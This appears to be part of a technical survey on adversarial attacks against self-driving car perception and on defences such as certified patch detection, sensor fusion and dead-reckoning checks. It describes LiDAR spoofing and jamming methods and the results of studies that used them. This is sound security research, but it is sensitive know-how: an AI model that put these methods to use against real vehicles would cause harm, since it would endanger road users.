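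| Position of the patch | Certified recall, ObjectSeeker | Certified recall, DetectorGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 82.3% | 24.2% |
| Close to the object but not on it | 48.9% | 8.3% |
| On the object | 10.3% | 0.7% |

ObjectSeeker only slightly lowered YOLOR's average precision on images without an attack, from 93.2% to 92.9%. These scores are for 2D boxes that overlap the true box by at least 50%, so they aren't comparable with the stricter 3D scores for LiDAR detectors. Some of the same researchers had earlier developed DetectorGuard, another certified defence.

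The bottom row is the most relevant to an attacker who can put a sticker on a vehicle or a sign. About nine in ten objects have no guarantee against such a patch. Many of them may still be detected under a particular attack, because an object loses its guarantee if even one patch position leaves too little of it to recognise. In an image of 1,240 by 375 pixels, a 1% patch is about 68 pixels square, which is large enough to cover a distant pedestrian completely, so that no detector could find that person in the image.

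The 82.3% is higher than the share of objects that the detector finds on clean images at this setting, which is 80%. This is possible because the certificate accepts any overlap between box and object, provided the class is correct. On VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, ObjectSeeker certified 58.9% of objects against far patches and 18.0% against patches on the object. These figures fell to 34.5% and 4.35% when averaged over increasingly strict coverage requirements.

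High coverage doesn't guarantee a useful position, because a box around the entire image covers every object in it. The group therefore built a version that guarantees more than 50% overlap, counting any excess area against the box. This version certified 48.3% of VOC objects, but works only against patches far from the object.

The certificates cover neither phantoms nor attacks that distort the entire image. Combining boxes from 120 masked copies may give a false box more chances to reach the planner. The certificates also depend on the labels in a test set. There are no labels on the road, so the car can't determine which objects ahead are certified.

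### What 120 masked copies cost

Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall improved little beyond 30 lines in each direction, so they used 30 by default. That means 4 × 30 = 120 masked copies and one original, or 121 detector runs for each image. If one run takes 5 milliseconds and the computer does them one after another, the costs are:

| Setting | Masked copies | Detector runs | Time per image |
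|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lines each way | 40 | 41 | 0.2 seconds |
| 30 lines each way | 120 | 121 | 0.6 seconds |
| 10 lines each way, against two patches | Up to 820 | Up to 821 | Up to 4.1 seconds |

At 10 images a second, the 121 runs per image for one camera would have to fit into 100 milliseconds, or 0.83 milliseconds each. A car with eight cameras would need 968 runs for every set of images.

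The runs are independent, so several processors can share them. With 10 lines each way, ObjectSeeker took 771 milliseconds per image on one Nvidia RTX A4000 graphics card and 117 on eight. Reducing the image size from 1,280 to 640 pixels cut the time to 40 milliseconds, while certified recall fell only from 58.8% to 58.4%. At 320 pixels, recall dropped to 41.2%. These results are for VOC photographs, in which many objects are large. A distant pedestrian in a road scene covers fewer pixels, so shrinking the image may reduce recall more.

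Eight graphics cards are a reasonable expense in a data centre but not in a car already on the road. DetectorGuard needs only about twice the computing load of the plain detector, and it certified more objects than ObjectSeeker when the load was kept below about 20 times the plain detector's. However, it raises an alarm instead of recovering the object, and with YOLOR it raised false alarms on 0.2% of clean KITTI images. At 10 images a second, that would be 72 false alarms an hour from each camera.

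Xiang and colleagues suggest applying ObjectSeeker to only some images in real-time systems. If a car used it on one image in ten, the average would fall from 121 runs per image to 13. But at ten images a second, the guarantee would apply only once a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time.

Two patches make the problem much harder because ObjectSeeker has to try pairs of masks, and most pairs hide more of the image than a single mask does. In a small test with two patches of 0.5% each, its estimated certified recall was 51.7% for patches far from the object and 5.1% for patches on it. The test covered only about one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of positions on 200 images, so these figures are not full certificates.

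### Models that drive directly from images

End-to-end driving models go straight from sensor data to driving commands, so they may not produce any boxes for ObjectSeeker to merge. Taking the union of 121 steering commands would not give a meaningful command.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA driving simulator. Both models drove a 1,130-metre route through heavy traffic at 20 images a second. The attacks affected only the cameras.

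One attack imitated the blur that occurs when sound waves affect a camera's image stabiliser. Another imitated the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference adds to the picture. The last made small digital changes to the image to produce ghost objects.

The researchers combined progress and safety into a driving score:

driving score = percentage of route completed × penalties for violations

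Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6 and each red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Blur had the clearest effect:

| Images blurred | Transfuser's driving score | Interfuser's driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
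| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With every image blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran 3 red lights before it got stuck about two thirds of the way along the route. Even two blurred images a second led to two collisions.

Interfuser has a safety controller, a separate component that limits the model's commands. Sahu and colleagues credit it with Interfuser's better results under attack. The controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time even without an attack, which is why Interfuser's normal score was only 74.2.

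The results for the other attacks were erratic. Transfuser scored 100 when severe interference affected one image in four and 21.6 when it affected one in eleven. Interfuser scored 100 under three of the interference settings, higher than its score with no attack. The scores appear to come from one drive per setting, and small changes early in a drive can alter the traffic the car meets later. Constant blur is clearly dangerous, but the smaller differences may be due to chance.

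### AD² as a separate alarm

AD² is a small neural network that runs beside the driving model and raises an alarm when the images look manipulated. It doesn't make the driving model itself more robust. It relies on the fact that neighbouring cameras should agree about what is in their overlapping views, and that consecutive images should differ only as much as movement explains.

For each of three cameras, AD² takes the current image and the previous one and reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer, a network that can compare all its inputs with one another, compares the three cameras, and another compares the two moments. AD² then classifies the current images as normal or as showing one of the three attacks. It doesn't need access to the driving model's internal data, so an operator could add it to a model bought from a supplier.

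AD² classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, while CyberDet, a detector from 2025, reached 98.1% accuracy. AD² is smaller, with 1.1 million parameters to CyberDet's 23.5 million, and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card.

A perfect score on this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on the same three attacks, though on a different route, and assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need acoustic or electromagnetic signals too precise to produce easily. That argument doesn't apply to the digital attack, which changes pixels directly.

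The same study suggests that unfamiliar attacks may be hard to detect. It also tested methods that learn what normal images look like and flag anything unusual, without training on attacks. These methods recognised the blur but none of the ghost-object images, and they wrongly flagged about three quarters of the samples without interference.

The false alarm rate is uncertain too. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but even if those samples were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 0.17% at 95% confidence. At 20 images a second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. All the images came from a simulator, whereas real cameras are also affected by glare, fog and dirt.

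### When to retrain and when to add a layer

The choice of defence often depends on how much access the operator has to the detector. An operator who buys a detector as a finished product can't retrain it, but can add CARLO after it or run AD² alongside it. ObjectSeeker also works with an unmodified detector if the computer is fast enough.

A carmaker with its own model should consider retraining when the detector fails to use evidence that is already in its input, as with occlusion. The best time is when a new version is due, because the team will be collecting data, training and validating anyway. If the current design can't distinguish the attack from a legitimate case, the team should prioritise changing the architecture over adding attack examples. Before releasing the new version, the team should compare how many pedestrians and partly hidden cars the old and new detectors miss at each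 distance. A lower attack success rate doesn't justify missing more real people close to the car.

A separate layer is a good response to a newly discovered attack because engineers can develop it without changing how the detector handles ordinary scenes. They can first run it without letting it affect the car's driving, count its false alarms, and switch it off if it causes trouble. A separate layer is also the better choice when the detector's input doesn't include the evidence of an attack, for example when that evidence is in earlier scans and the detector processes only the current one.

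Checking the detector's output boxes can't find a hidden object. If enough of the object remains in the sensor data, retraining, filtering or masking may help the detector find it. AD² could flag an image as unreliable, but it wouldn't show where a hidden pedestrian is.

Using both approaches can reduce the risk further, but SVF and CARLO both rely on occlusion, so a phantom behind a real vehicle can fool both. More phantoms would therefore get past the combination than the roughly 0.13% (2.3% × 5.5%) expected if the two failed independently. A layer that uses different evidence, such as an object's history over several scans, would complement SVF better. Engineers should retrain the detector first and then tune the layer to it.

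## Comparing the sensors the car already has

Most of the defences so far look for errors within one sensor's data. A car with several sensors can also compare their data, which may expose an attack that deceives only one of them. How well this works depends on how many sensors measure the same thing and how many of those the attacker can deceive.

### How many readings it takes

Suppose n sensors measure the same quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, and an attacker can falsify at most s of the readings. Assume for now that genuine readings agree exactly.

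To notice a conflict, the software needs at least one genuine reading that contradicts the false ones:

n ≥ s + 1

If every reading is false, the attacker can make them all agree, and no conflict appears.

To recover the true value by agreement, the software needs more genuine readings than false ones:

n ≥ 2s + 1

If one sensor reports 20 metres and another 40, either could be wrong. A third reading of 40 shows that 40 is correct, provided that at most one of the three is false. If half the readings are false, they can agree on one value while the genuine readings agree on another, and the readings alone can't be used to tell which group is right.

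| Sensors measuring the quantity | False readings the software can notice | False readings it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| One camera | 0 | 0 |
| Camera and LiDAR | 1 | 0 |
| Camera, LiDAR and radar | 2 | 1 |

If two of three readings are false and agree with each other, the software can still detect the conflict, but a majority vote picks the wrong value.

One false reading can distort an ordinary average. If two sensors correctly read 40 metres and a third reads 10, the average is 30. To tolerate up to s false readings, a fault-tolerant average first discards the s highest and s lowest readings. With three sensors and one false reading, only the middle value remains, and it is either genuine or lies between two genuine readings.

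Control engineers call the wider problem secure state estimation, which means working out the true condition of a changing system when an attacker controls some of its sensors. Hallyburton and colleagues cite *Robustness of Attack-Resilient State Estimators*, a 2014 paper by Pajic, Weimer and others, among the works that suggest fusion helps when an attacker can't reach every sensor.

### Why two sensors may give only one good distance

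The rule counts readings of the same quantity, and a car's sensors measure different quantities well. A camera gives an object's direction precisely but has to infer its distance, for example from its apparent size:

distance = focal length × real height / height in the image

The software has no measurement of a vehicle's real height. If it uses a height of 1.5 metres for a van that is actually 1.8 metres tall and 30 metres away, it calculates a distance of 25 metres. Modern networks also use context, such as where the wheels meet the road, which reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them.

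The sensors' readings differ even without an attack, so the software has to tolerate some disagreement. If the camera's estimate can be off by 5 metres in normal use, an attacker can shift the LiDAR's reading by several metres without the mismatch looking suspicious.

A car with one forward camera and a LiDAR has two good readings of an object's direction but only one good reading of its distance. Radar adds a good distance reading, but its angles are coarse. At 50 metres, a 2-degree error shifts the measured position about 1.7 metres sideways, so the software may be unable to determine which of two neighbouring vehicles the radar measured. A car with all three sensors comes closer to meeting the rule for correcting one false distance, but only if the software can match their readings to the same object.

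### Moving an object along the camera's line of sight

In a camera image, a vehicle fits inside a rectangle. Lines from the camera through the rectangle's edges enclose a widening region called a frustum, and the vehicle could be anywhere along it. In the frustum attack by Hallyburton's group, which also got past CARLO, an attacker places false LiDAR points inside this region, in front of or behind the real vehicle.

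The false points agree with the camera image at any distance. Fusion software may then match the real vehicle's image to the false points. It may report a second vehicle, lose the real one, or do both. If it does both, the vehicle seems to have moved along the camera's line of sight. The attacker doesn't have to interfere with the camera or know which detector the car uses.

Fusion worked well against phantoms placed without regard to the camera image. Three of the four camera-LiDAR detectors tested on KITTI generally accepted fewer than 5% of them. The fourth, EPNet, did worse, probably because nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

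The group then simulated more than 75 million frustum attacks on these four detectors and three that use only LiDAR. For each real vehicle, it tried many combinations of distance and number of points (up to 200). When the vehicle was 15 to 60 metres away, at least one combination created a phantom in nearly every case. The only exception, one fusion detector, resisted somewhat better beyond 40 metres. At 35 metres, at least one combination hid about half of the real vehicles from every detector except EPNet.

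These figures show how many vehicles an attacker could exploit with the right settings, not how often a single attempt succeeds. Still, the attack needed few points, usually fewer than 20 on average, and randomly scattered points worked about as well as points in the shape of a car. In one example, 20 false points behind a car drew the detector's box away from the car's own 238 points.

A phantom must also get past the tracker, which normally rejects detections too far from an object's predicted position. In a simulated junction, the attack moved the false points gradually over ten frames, or two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of the ten detections and predicted a collision about one second away. In a motorway scene, five frames of false points made the car ahead appear to accelerate away when its speed had not changed, which would have caused adaptive cruise control to speed up.

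In a separate test, Apollo processed altered camera and LiDAR recordings from a simulator and made an emergency stop for an object that did not exist. The evidence from real equipment is more limited. Hallyburton's group showed that a spoofing device could move false points behind a real car, but the device and the LiDAR under attack were both stationary. That limitation matters less now, because *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment that can follow a moving LiDAR.

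### Keeping a separate score for each sensor

In *What Would Trojans Do?*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed two kinds of fusion to resist such attacks. They assumed that the attacker had hidden a Trojan (malicious code or circuitry) in the LiDAR. The Trojan can change the distances in the LiDAR's data before the car's computer receives them, but it can't change the camera images. It is a demanding test because it can control the points more finely than a roadside laser can.

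Software can first check, with little computation, whether the number of points is plausible, whether packets arrive on time, and whether the second return from a pulse lies farther away than the first when the sensor's settings require it. But the attacks in the Trojan study pass all these checks.

Ordinary fusion offered limited help because it relied heavily on the LiDAR. In a test that added random errors to the inputs of EagerMOT, a tracker that uses both the camera and the LiDAR, errors of about 100 pixels in the camera's boxes hardly affected its accuracy, while errors of about half a metre in the LiDAR's boxes greatly reduced it.

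One reason is the way trackers decide whether an object exists. They keep a score for each object, the logarithm of the odds that it is real:

score = ln(probability that it is real / probability that it is false)

In each frame, a detection that fits the object's predicted path raises the score. If a sensor fails to detect the object, the score changes by

ln(1 − expected detection probability)

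If a camera should detect a car 90% of the time, each miss lowers an object's score by 2.3 points, because ln(0.1) is about −2.3. Suppose a phantom fits its predicted path so well that each LiDAR detection adds 3 points. Its score then rises by 0.7 points per frame, even though the camera never detects it. After ten frames, a score that started at zero has reached 7, equivalent to a 99.9% probability that the phantom is real.

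The first of the two designs adds a data-asymmetry monitor, which keeps a score for each sensor as well as the total. It accepts an object only if

total score ≥ confirmation threshold

and

difference between the LiDAR and camera scores < disagreement threshold

In the example, the LiDAR score is 30 after ten frames and the camera score is −23. The difference of 53 shows that the object is a phantom. Using the total alone, the system would have confirmed it as real.

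The monitor is much weaker against the frustum attack because the camera detects a vehicle in the phantom's direction, so both scores can rise together.

Comparing the sensors' scores could also reject real objects. At night, a LiDAR may detect a pedestrian that the camera misses, and the scores would diverge just as they do for a phantom object. Lowering the camera's expected detection probability in the dark would reduce the penalty for each miss, but the LiDAR score would still rise above the camera's. Engineers therefore need to test the disagreement threshold in darkness, glare and rain, as well as on clear days.

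### Giving the camera its own estimate of distance

The second design makes the camera produce its own distance estimates, so that a phantom has to match the real vehicle's distance as well as its direction:

1. PointPillars finds objects in the LiDAR data and draws 3D boxes around them.
2. A second network, PGD, estimates 3D boxes from the camera image alone.
3. Each sensor has its own tracker.
4. The software matches the LiDAR tracks to the camera tracks by their 3D positions and remembers the matches over time.
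5. It merges each matched pair with covariance intersection, a method of combining uncertain estimates whose errors may be related. It rejects objects that only one sensor supports.

In this design, the camera's distance estimates can be less accurate than the LiDAR's, as long as they are accurate enough to show when the two sensors disagree about where the object is.

The researchers tested four designs on 36 KITTI scenes and 135 nuScenes scenes. They counted a scene as unsafe if the attack made the car perceive danger in more frames than it did without the attack. The table gives the KITTI results:

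| Design | Unsafe scenes, ordinary phantom | Unsafe scenes, frustum attack | Extra objects missed per frame, removal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 97% | 65% | 0.49 |
| Ordinary fusion | 56% | 60% | 0.06 |
| Fusion with the monitor | 25% | 35% | 0.42 |
| Separate tracks | 3% | 0% | 0.43 |

Separate tracks almost eliminated needless reactions to phantoms. The result for the frustum attack was nearly as good on nuScenes, at 1%.

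Both secure designs did worse than ordinary fusion in the last column, where a Trojan erased a vehicle from the LiDAR data. Ordinary fusion usually kept tracking the vehicle, apparently because the camera still detected it, while the secure designs lost it far more often. On nuScenes the gap was smaller, with ordinary fusion missing 0.15 extra objects per frame and each secure design missing 0.28.

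With two sensors, a disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. The LiDAR may be reporting an object that isn't there, or it may have missed a real car that the camera still detects. Both secure designs assume that the object is false and remove it, which prevents needless braking but risks a collision if the object is real. Tesla has argued against mixing sensors on the grounds that such conflicts are hard to resolve.

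The study's safety score doesn't capture this risk because it counts scenes where the car detects a danger that isn't there, but not scenes where the car classifies its surroundings as safe when it is about to hit something. The authors acknowledge that they still need to test the second case.

They also state in their introduction that separate tracks kept safety incidents below 5% for all attacks. In their detailed results, however, the rates on KITTI were 8% and 14% for two replay attacks, in which the LiDAR outputs old scans in their original order or in reverse. These rates are uncertain because they represent only three and five of 36 scenes, but both exceed 5%. Even without an attack, separate tracks missed somewhat more real objects than the other designs.

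A carmaker could keep the separate tracks and change what happens after a disagreement. If only one sensor detects an object, the software could leave it in the scene but mark it as uncertain, so that the planner could still react to it. This would bring back some false braking, but a real vehicle that had vanished from the LiDAR data would stay in the scene if the camera still detected it. If the car has radar, a return at one of the two distances could help settle the conflict.

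### Checking the car's position against its motion

A car also uses its sensors to work out where it is. Many systems align each LiDAR scan as closely as possible with earlier scans or a map to calculate how far the car has moved. When the software builds the map as it goes, this is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

False points can spoil the alignment. Nagata's group simulated attacks on three SLAM systems and counted an attack as successful if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. The group's new attack succeeded 87.2% of the time on average, compared with 22.8% for an earlier attack that used a fixed pattern of points. Much smaller errors can also be dangerous. The group cites an analysis in which an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, could take a car out of its lane.

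The group's defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the LiDAR-based estimate of the car's movement with one from dead reckoning, which adds up the car's movements from a known starting point. Dead reckoning uses inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, and can also use wheel-rotation sensors. Cars commonly have these sensors already, and false laser pulses don't affect them.

ISD-SLAM combines the disagreement in direction and speed into one number:

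disagreement = direction weight × direction error + speed weight × speed error

When this number exceeds a threshold, ISD-SLAM discards the LiDAR-based position and switches to dead reckoning. After the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

When the LiDAR point cloud disagrees with the car's wheel and inertial data, the software has a reason to trust the latter, because a laser can falsify the point cloud but not the wheel rotation. It has no such reason to favour either sensor when camera and LiDAR disagree. This reasoning would fail if an attacker could also alter the inertial data.

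In simulated attacks on routes that the group had not used for tuning, ISD-SLAM had 96% precision and 97% recall. It also prevented the sharp growth in position error that occurred without it. The group tested the attack with real equipment but the defence only in simulation.

As with CARLO, high precision in tests doesn't show how often false alarms would occur on ordinary drives. A carmaker needs to measure false alarms per hour on such drives, including on wet roads where wheels slip.

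Dead reckoning also gets less accurate with time. A constant acceleration error produces a position error of

½ × acceleration error × time²

With an acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the position estimate is off by 0.1 metres after 2 seconds and 2.5 metres after 10. Wheel sensors can slow the growth of this error, but the car can't rely on dead reckoning indefinitely.

The restart can also misplace the car, because ISD-SLAM assumes constant velocity when it estimates how far the car moved between detecting the attack and restarting SLAM. If a car slows steadily from 10 to 5 metres per second over 5 seconds, it travels 37.5 metres, but the assumption gives 50. The restarted path would begin 12.5 metres too far ahead unless another source corrected it.

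Nagata and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing the weights is difficult when the route is unknown. The weights may matter less for a shuttle on a fixed route than for a private car. The tests also don't cover an adaptive attacker who shifts the estimated position slowly enough to stay below the threshold. ISD-SLAM is promising against sudden position errors, but it doesn't remove phantoms from the scene or restore hidden objects.

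### Deceiving several sensors at once

Comparison fails if an attacker can make all the sensors agree on something false. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception, published between 2019 and 2025, and found only seven that attacked sensor fusion. Four of the seven targeted more than one sensor. The other three targeted one sensor and relied on the fusion software to accept that sensor's false data, as the frustum attack does.

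A physical object can deceive several sensors without any electronic equipment. The survey includes studies in which an object's shape and surface prevented both camera and LiDAR detectors from recognising it, and one in which the object also deceived radar. Under the counting rule, one object can therefore falsify two or three readings at once. Adding another type of sensor doesn't help if the same object deceives that sensor too.

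These attacks usually require detailed knowledge of the car's detectors, or similar ones, because the attacker has to design the object to exploit their weaknesses. The object is physically there, so an occupancy grid may mark its space as occupied unless too little laser light returns from it.

An attacker could instead send matching false signals to two sensors. Khan's group simulated this by adding a picture of a pedestrian to KITTI camera images and a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR scans. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave to a real car in the same scene.

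The test provides little evidence about fusion, however. Khan's group described PointPillars, the model it used, as a fusion model, but both studies by Hallyburton's group classify it as a LiDAR-only detector. If Khan's group used the standard version, the false points alone produced the pedestrian, and the picture made no difference. The group also reported one representative result without a success rate, and it edited recordings instead of sending signals to real sensors. A real attacker would have to align the two false signals in position and time, and the camera's infrared filter would weaken an invisible laser.

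The risk is plausible even though this demonstration is weak. Khan's group found that 16 of the 48 studies propose fusion as a defence without offering evidence that it would stop the attacks they describe. Anyone assessing a car should therefore ask which attacks its fusion software has been tested against. A result against phantoms in empty space is weak evidence about the frustum attack, and neither kind of test covers an object that deceives every detector.

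### What overlapping cameras and successive frames add

Two cameras with overlapping views can measure distance. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, and the difference, called disparity, shrinks as the object gets farther away:

distance = focal length × gap between cameras / disparity

The error grows with the square of the distance. For two cameras 30 centimetres apart, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of half a pixel, the results are:

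| Distance to the object | Approximate error |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.17 m |
| 30 m | 1.5 m |
| 60 m | 6 m |

Such a pair could easily show that a phantom 7 metres behind a car doesn't match a real car at 30 metres. At 60 metres, the difference would be close to the normal error. In many cars, the forward cameras are also closer together or have different lenses, which makes accurate matching harder.

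The software must also make the right comparison. LIFE, a defence that Liu and Park published in 2021, uses a LiDAR and two overlapping cameras. Hallyburton's group argued, without rebuilding LIFE, that it would miss frustum attacks. LIFE mainly compares the sensors by projecting the LiDAR data onto the camera image, where the false points line up with the real vehicle. It also calculates distances from the cameras, but only for a small set of image features, which may not include any where the phantom appears. Liu and Park had already reported that LIFE often misses false points behind or very close to real objects.

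Successive frames from one camera can provide distance too, because objects look larger as the car approaches. If the car drives 5 metres towards a parked van and the van's image becomes 20% wider, then

remaining distance = 5 / (1.2 − 1) = 25 metres

This calculation works only if the van stays still and the software knows how far the car has moved. If the vehicle ahead travels at the same speed as the car, its image stays the same size and the calculation gives no distance. The software can still use the image to detect a false LiDAR track. If the LiDAR data shows the vehicle moving from 25 to 35 metres away, its image should shrink to about 71% of its former width, so an unchanged image would reveal the motorway version of the frustum attack.

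Neither method fully replaces a different type of sensor. Darkness and glare affect overlapping cameras alike, and the same patch may deceive both. If an attacker controls a LiDAR, ten frames from it don't provide ten independent checks. Comparing frames helps against brief errors, but a consistent attack can get through, as it did when the tracker at the simulated junction accepted eight false detections. A carmaker should use both methods where the cameras allow it, since they need no new hardware. Any decision to add a sensor then depends on its price and installation cost.

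A car that already has a radio link to other vehicles can also compare its LiDAR scan with theirs to find phantoms and hidden objects. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this. The method detected each type of attack in simulation, but it assumes that at most one attack happens at a time and that a spoofing device can reach only one LiDAR. It also needs a neighbour that can see the same area, and a neighbour that sends altered scans could introduce false objects.

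## What software cannot recover from the sensor data

Every defence so far looks for a difference between false data and the data that a real scene would produce. If there is no difference, better software won't help, and the car needs another source of information.

### When two scenes produce the same data

A software defence's answer depends only on its input. If a scan with a phantom car contains exactly the same numbers as a scan with a real car, the defence gives the same answer for both, so it either accepts the phantom or rejects the real car. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the chance of rejection is still the same for both.

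Attackers rarely copy a real scene perfectly, so the overlap is usually partial. Suppose one phantom in five has a detectable flaw and the other four look just like real cars. A check can catch the flawed fifth without rejecting any real cars, but for the rest it can only guess. At best,

share of phantoms caught = 20% + 80% × share of real cars rejected

To catch 60% of the phantoms, the check would have to reject half of the real cars.

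CARLO's penetration ratio, the share of points in line with a box that lie behind it, shows how a phantom approaches this limit. In the earlier example with 2,000 rays, a real car has a ratio of 0.02. A phantom gives these values:

| False points | Rays that pass through | Penetration ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,940 | 0.97 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.90 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 0.25 |
| 1,960 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

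With 1,960 false points, the phantom has the same ratio as the real car. With 2,000, no rays get through at all.

Sun and colleagues expected the difference to disappear sooner, at around 1,500 points. In the example, a ratio of 0.25 is still far from 0.02, so a check with perfect boxes could tell a phantom from a real car. But imperfect boxes and points from the road surface make the difference less clear. Some real cars also return only 1,500 points, and a phantom with that many could then block every ray.

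The 1,500 figure is therefore a rough estimate for a car 5 to 8 metres ahead. An attacker needs far fewer points at longer distances, where a real car also returns far fewer.

Sun's group considered emergency braking the safer choice when the software can't tell whether a car is real. Braking avoids hitting a real car, but it also lets an attacker make the vehicle brake needlessly.

### How attackers got past 200 points

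In 2017, researchers could add only about 10 controlled points to a scan from the VLP-16 lidar. Others reached 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020, and *You Can't See Me* later reported altering about 4,000.

In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues improved the attack equipment and injected more than 6,000 false points across over 80 degrees of the sensor's view. They could draw the outline of a car, a person or a line of text. Earlier researchers had found that daylight and distance weakened the attack considerably. With the new equipment, the number of false points hardly fell as the distance grew from 2 to 10 metres, and was higher outdoors than indoors.

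The group compared its result with a nearby car in KITTI, which occupies 2,000 points and 15 degrees. That comparison understates the attacker's advantage, because KITTI's sensor has 64 lasers and the VLP-16 has 16. The VLP-16 records about 80 points per degree, so a car 15 degrees wide can return at most 1,200 points, a fifth of the number the attacker could alter.

Sato's group concluded that CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher all rely on the assumption that an attacker can't fake a complete and accurate car, and that this assumption no longer holds for this sensor.

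Within a scan, each false point was off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern was also displaced by about 35 centimetres, varying from scan to scan. If these displacements are independent, the phantom typically jumps half a metre between scans. At ten scans a second, a tracker would calculate false speeds of around 5 metres per second, first in one direction and then in another. Software that compares scans could look for this jitter even if each scan looked genuine. The group didn't test such a check, and better timing in the attack equipment would reduce the jitter.

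### What newer LiDARs stopped

The VLP-16 dates from 2016, and almost all earlier attack research used it. Sato's group tested nine LiDARs, including six newer ones from 2019 to 2021. The attackers could draw a chosen shape only on the VLP-16.

The group published point counts for seven of the nine. The last two columns describe jamming, in which a flood of pulses replaces genuine points with random ones:

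| LiDAR | Protective feature | False points added | Genuine points removed | Share removed in the attacked directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 | 72% |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 | 44% |
| RoboSense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 | 25% |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 19,200 | 80% |
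| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | 206,000 | 91% |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 | 2% |

The Ouster did well because the group had no attack laser of the right wavelength, so its score is weak evidence about random timing. The Helios has an unusually tall field of view, which lowers its average. In the middle of that view, where other vehicles appear, it lost points at about the same rate as most of the other sensors.

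Random timing makes phantoms harder to create because the attacker can't predict when the sensor will fire its next pulse. The false points appear at the wrong distances, so a car-shaped pattern spreads along the line of sight. Sato's group simulated this on five detectors trained on KITTI. Without random timing, the detectors reported the phantom in 80% to 100% of trials. With random timing, each detector's average fell to between 16% and 34%.

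The benefit depended heavily on the detector's training data. PointPillars trained on nuScenes reported the phantom in every trial, whatever the timing, while a version trained on data from Waymo, the robotaxi company, did so in 16% of trials on average. The nuScenes version could recognise a vehicle from as few as 10 points, so it was easy to fool with phantoms but hard to blind to real vehicles. The Waymo version had the opposite weakness. An operator can choose training data to counter the more serious threat, but reducing one kind of error this way increases the other.

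Random timing protects much less against removal, because a jammer that sends pulses constantly doesn't need to predict the sensor's next pulse. In a test with real vehicles, jamming hid five cars from Apollo's detector in all 100 scans of a 10-second recording.

The group also simulated a self-driving car that approached a stationary car at 40 km/h. When the attack began 18 to 20 metres away, the self-driving car crashed in all ten runs at each distance with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. It never crashed with the XT32, because the jammer rarely matched the sensor's fingerprint and most of the stationary car's points survived. The fingerprint barely helped against phantoms, because about 100 false points still got through, enough for most detectors to report a car.

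Nonaka and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up by Sato and others that overturned the XT32's good result. In it, an adaptive attack defeated fingerprinted LiDARs at high speed and long distance. An operator should still find out which features its LiDARs have, but random timing or a timing fingerprint is no longer a good reason to rule out removal attacks.

### Why a lost return is harder to deal with than a false one

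When an attacker removes a pedestrian's returns, the point cloud no longer contains the measurements the software would need to work out that something is missing, where it is, how large it is and which way it is moving. A phantom object, by contrast, leaves points that the software can examine.

Suppose an attack clears a sector 5 degrees wide. The width of the hidden area grows with distance:

width = 2 × distance × sin(angle / 2)

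The hidden sector is 0.87 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, enough to hide a pedestrian, and 1.74 metres wide at 20 metres, about the width of a car seen from behind. If the LiDAR scan shows the sector as empty whether it contains a pedestrian, a car or only road, software cannot determine from that scan which is there.

Software may still detect the gap. A normal road returns many points, so a whole sector with none is suspicious. But wet asphalt and dark paint can also return too little light to register, so some gaps are harmless.

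The attack in *You Can't See Me* produces such a gap by exploiting two ordinary features of LiDAR processing. The sensor gives priority to the strongest echo in each direction, and later software discards points that appear very close to the sensor, because these are often reflections from the car's own body. The attack replaces a genuine echo with a strong false one in this discarded zone, so neither echo reaches the detector.

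The object was still missing when the VLP-16 was set to report two echoes per pulse instead of one.

The software's filter may delete useful evidence. By default, Apollo discards VLP-16 points closer than 90 centimetres, while the sensor's firmware discards only those closer than 40. A carmaker could examine the points between 40 and 90 centimetres before deleting them, since a dense arc of strong returns there would suggest an attack. This wouldn't reveal false echoes closer than 40 centimetres, because the sensor doesn't output them.

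### How well removal worked on moving vehicles

The researchers mounted a VLP-16 lidar on a car and drove it at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone 5 metres ahead, while the attack equipment tracked the sensor. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and every point 83.6% of the time. When the sensor was on a small robot moving towards a pedestrian at 0.1 metres per second, the figures were 95.9% and 85.4%.

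These speeds are far below normal traffic speeds, and a cone is a small target. The test shows that an attacker can follow a moving sensor, but the success rates may not hold for a car at 50 km/h.

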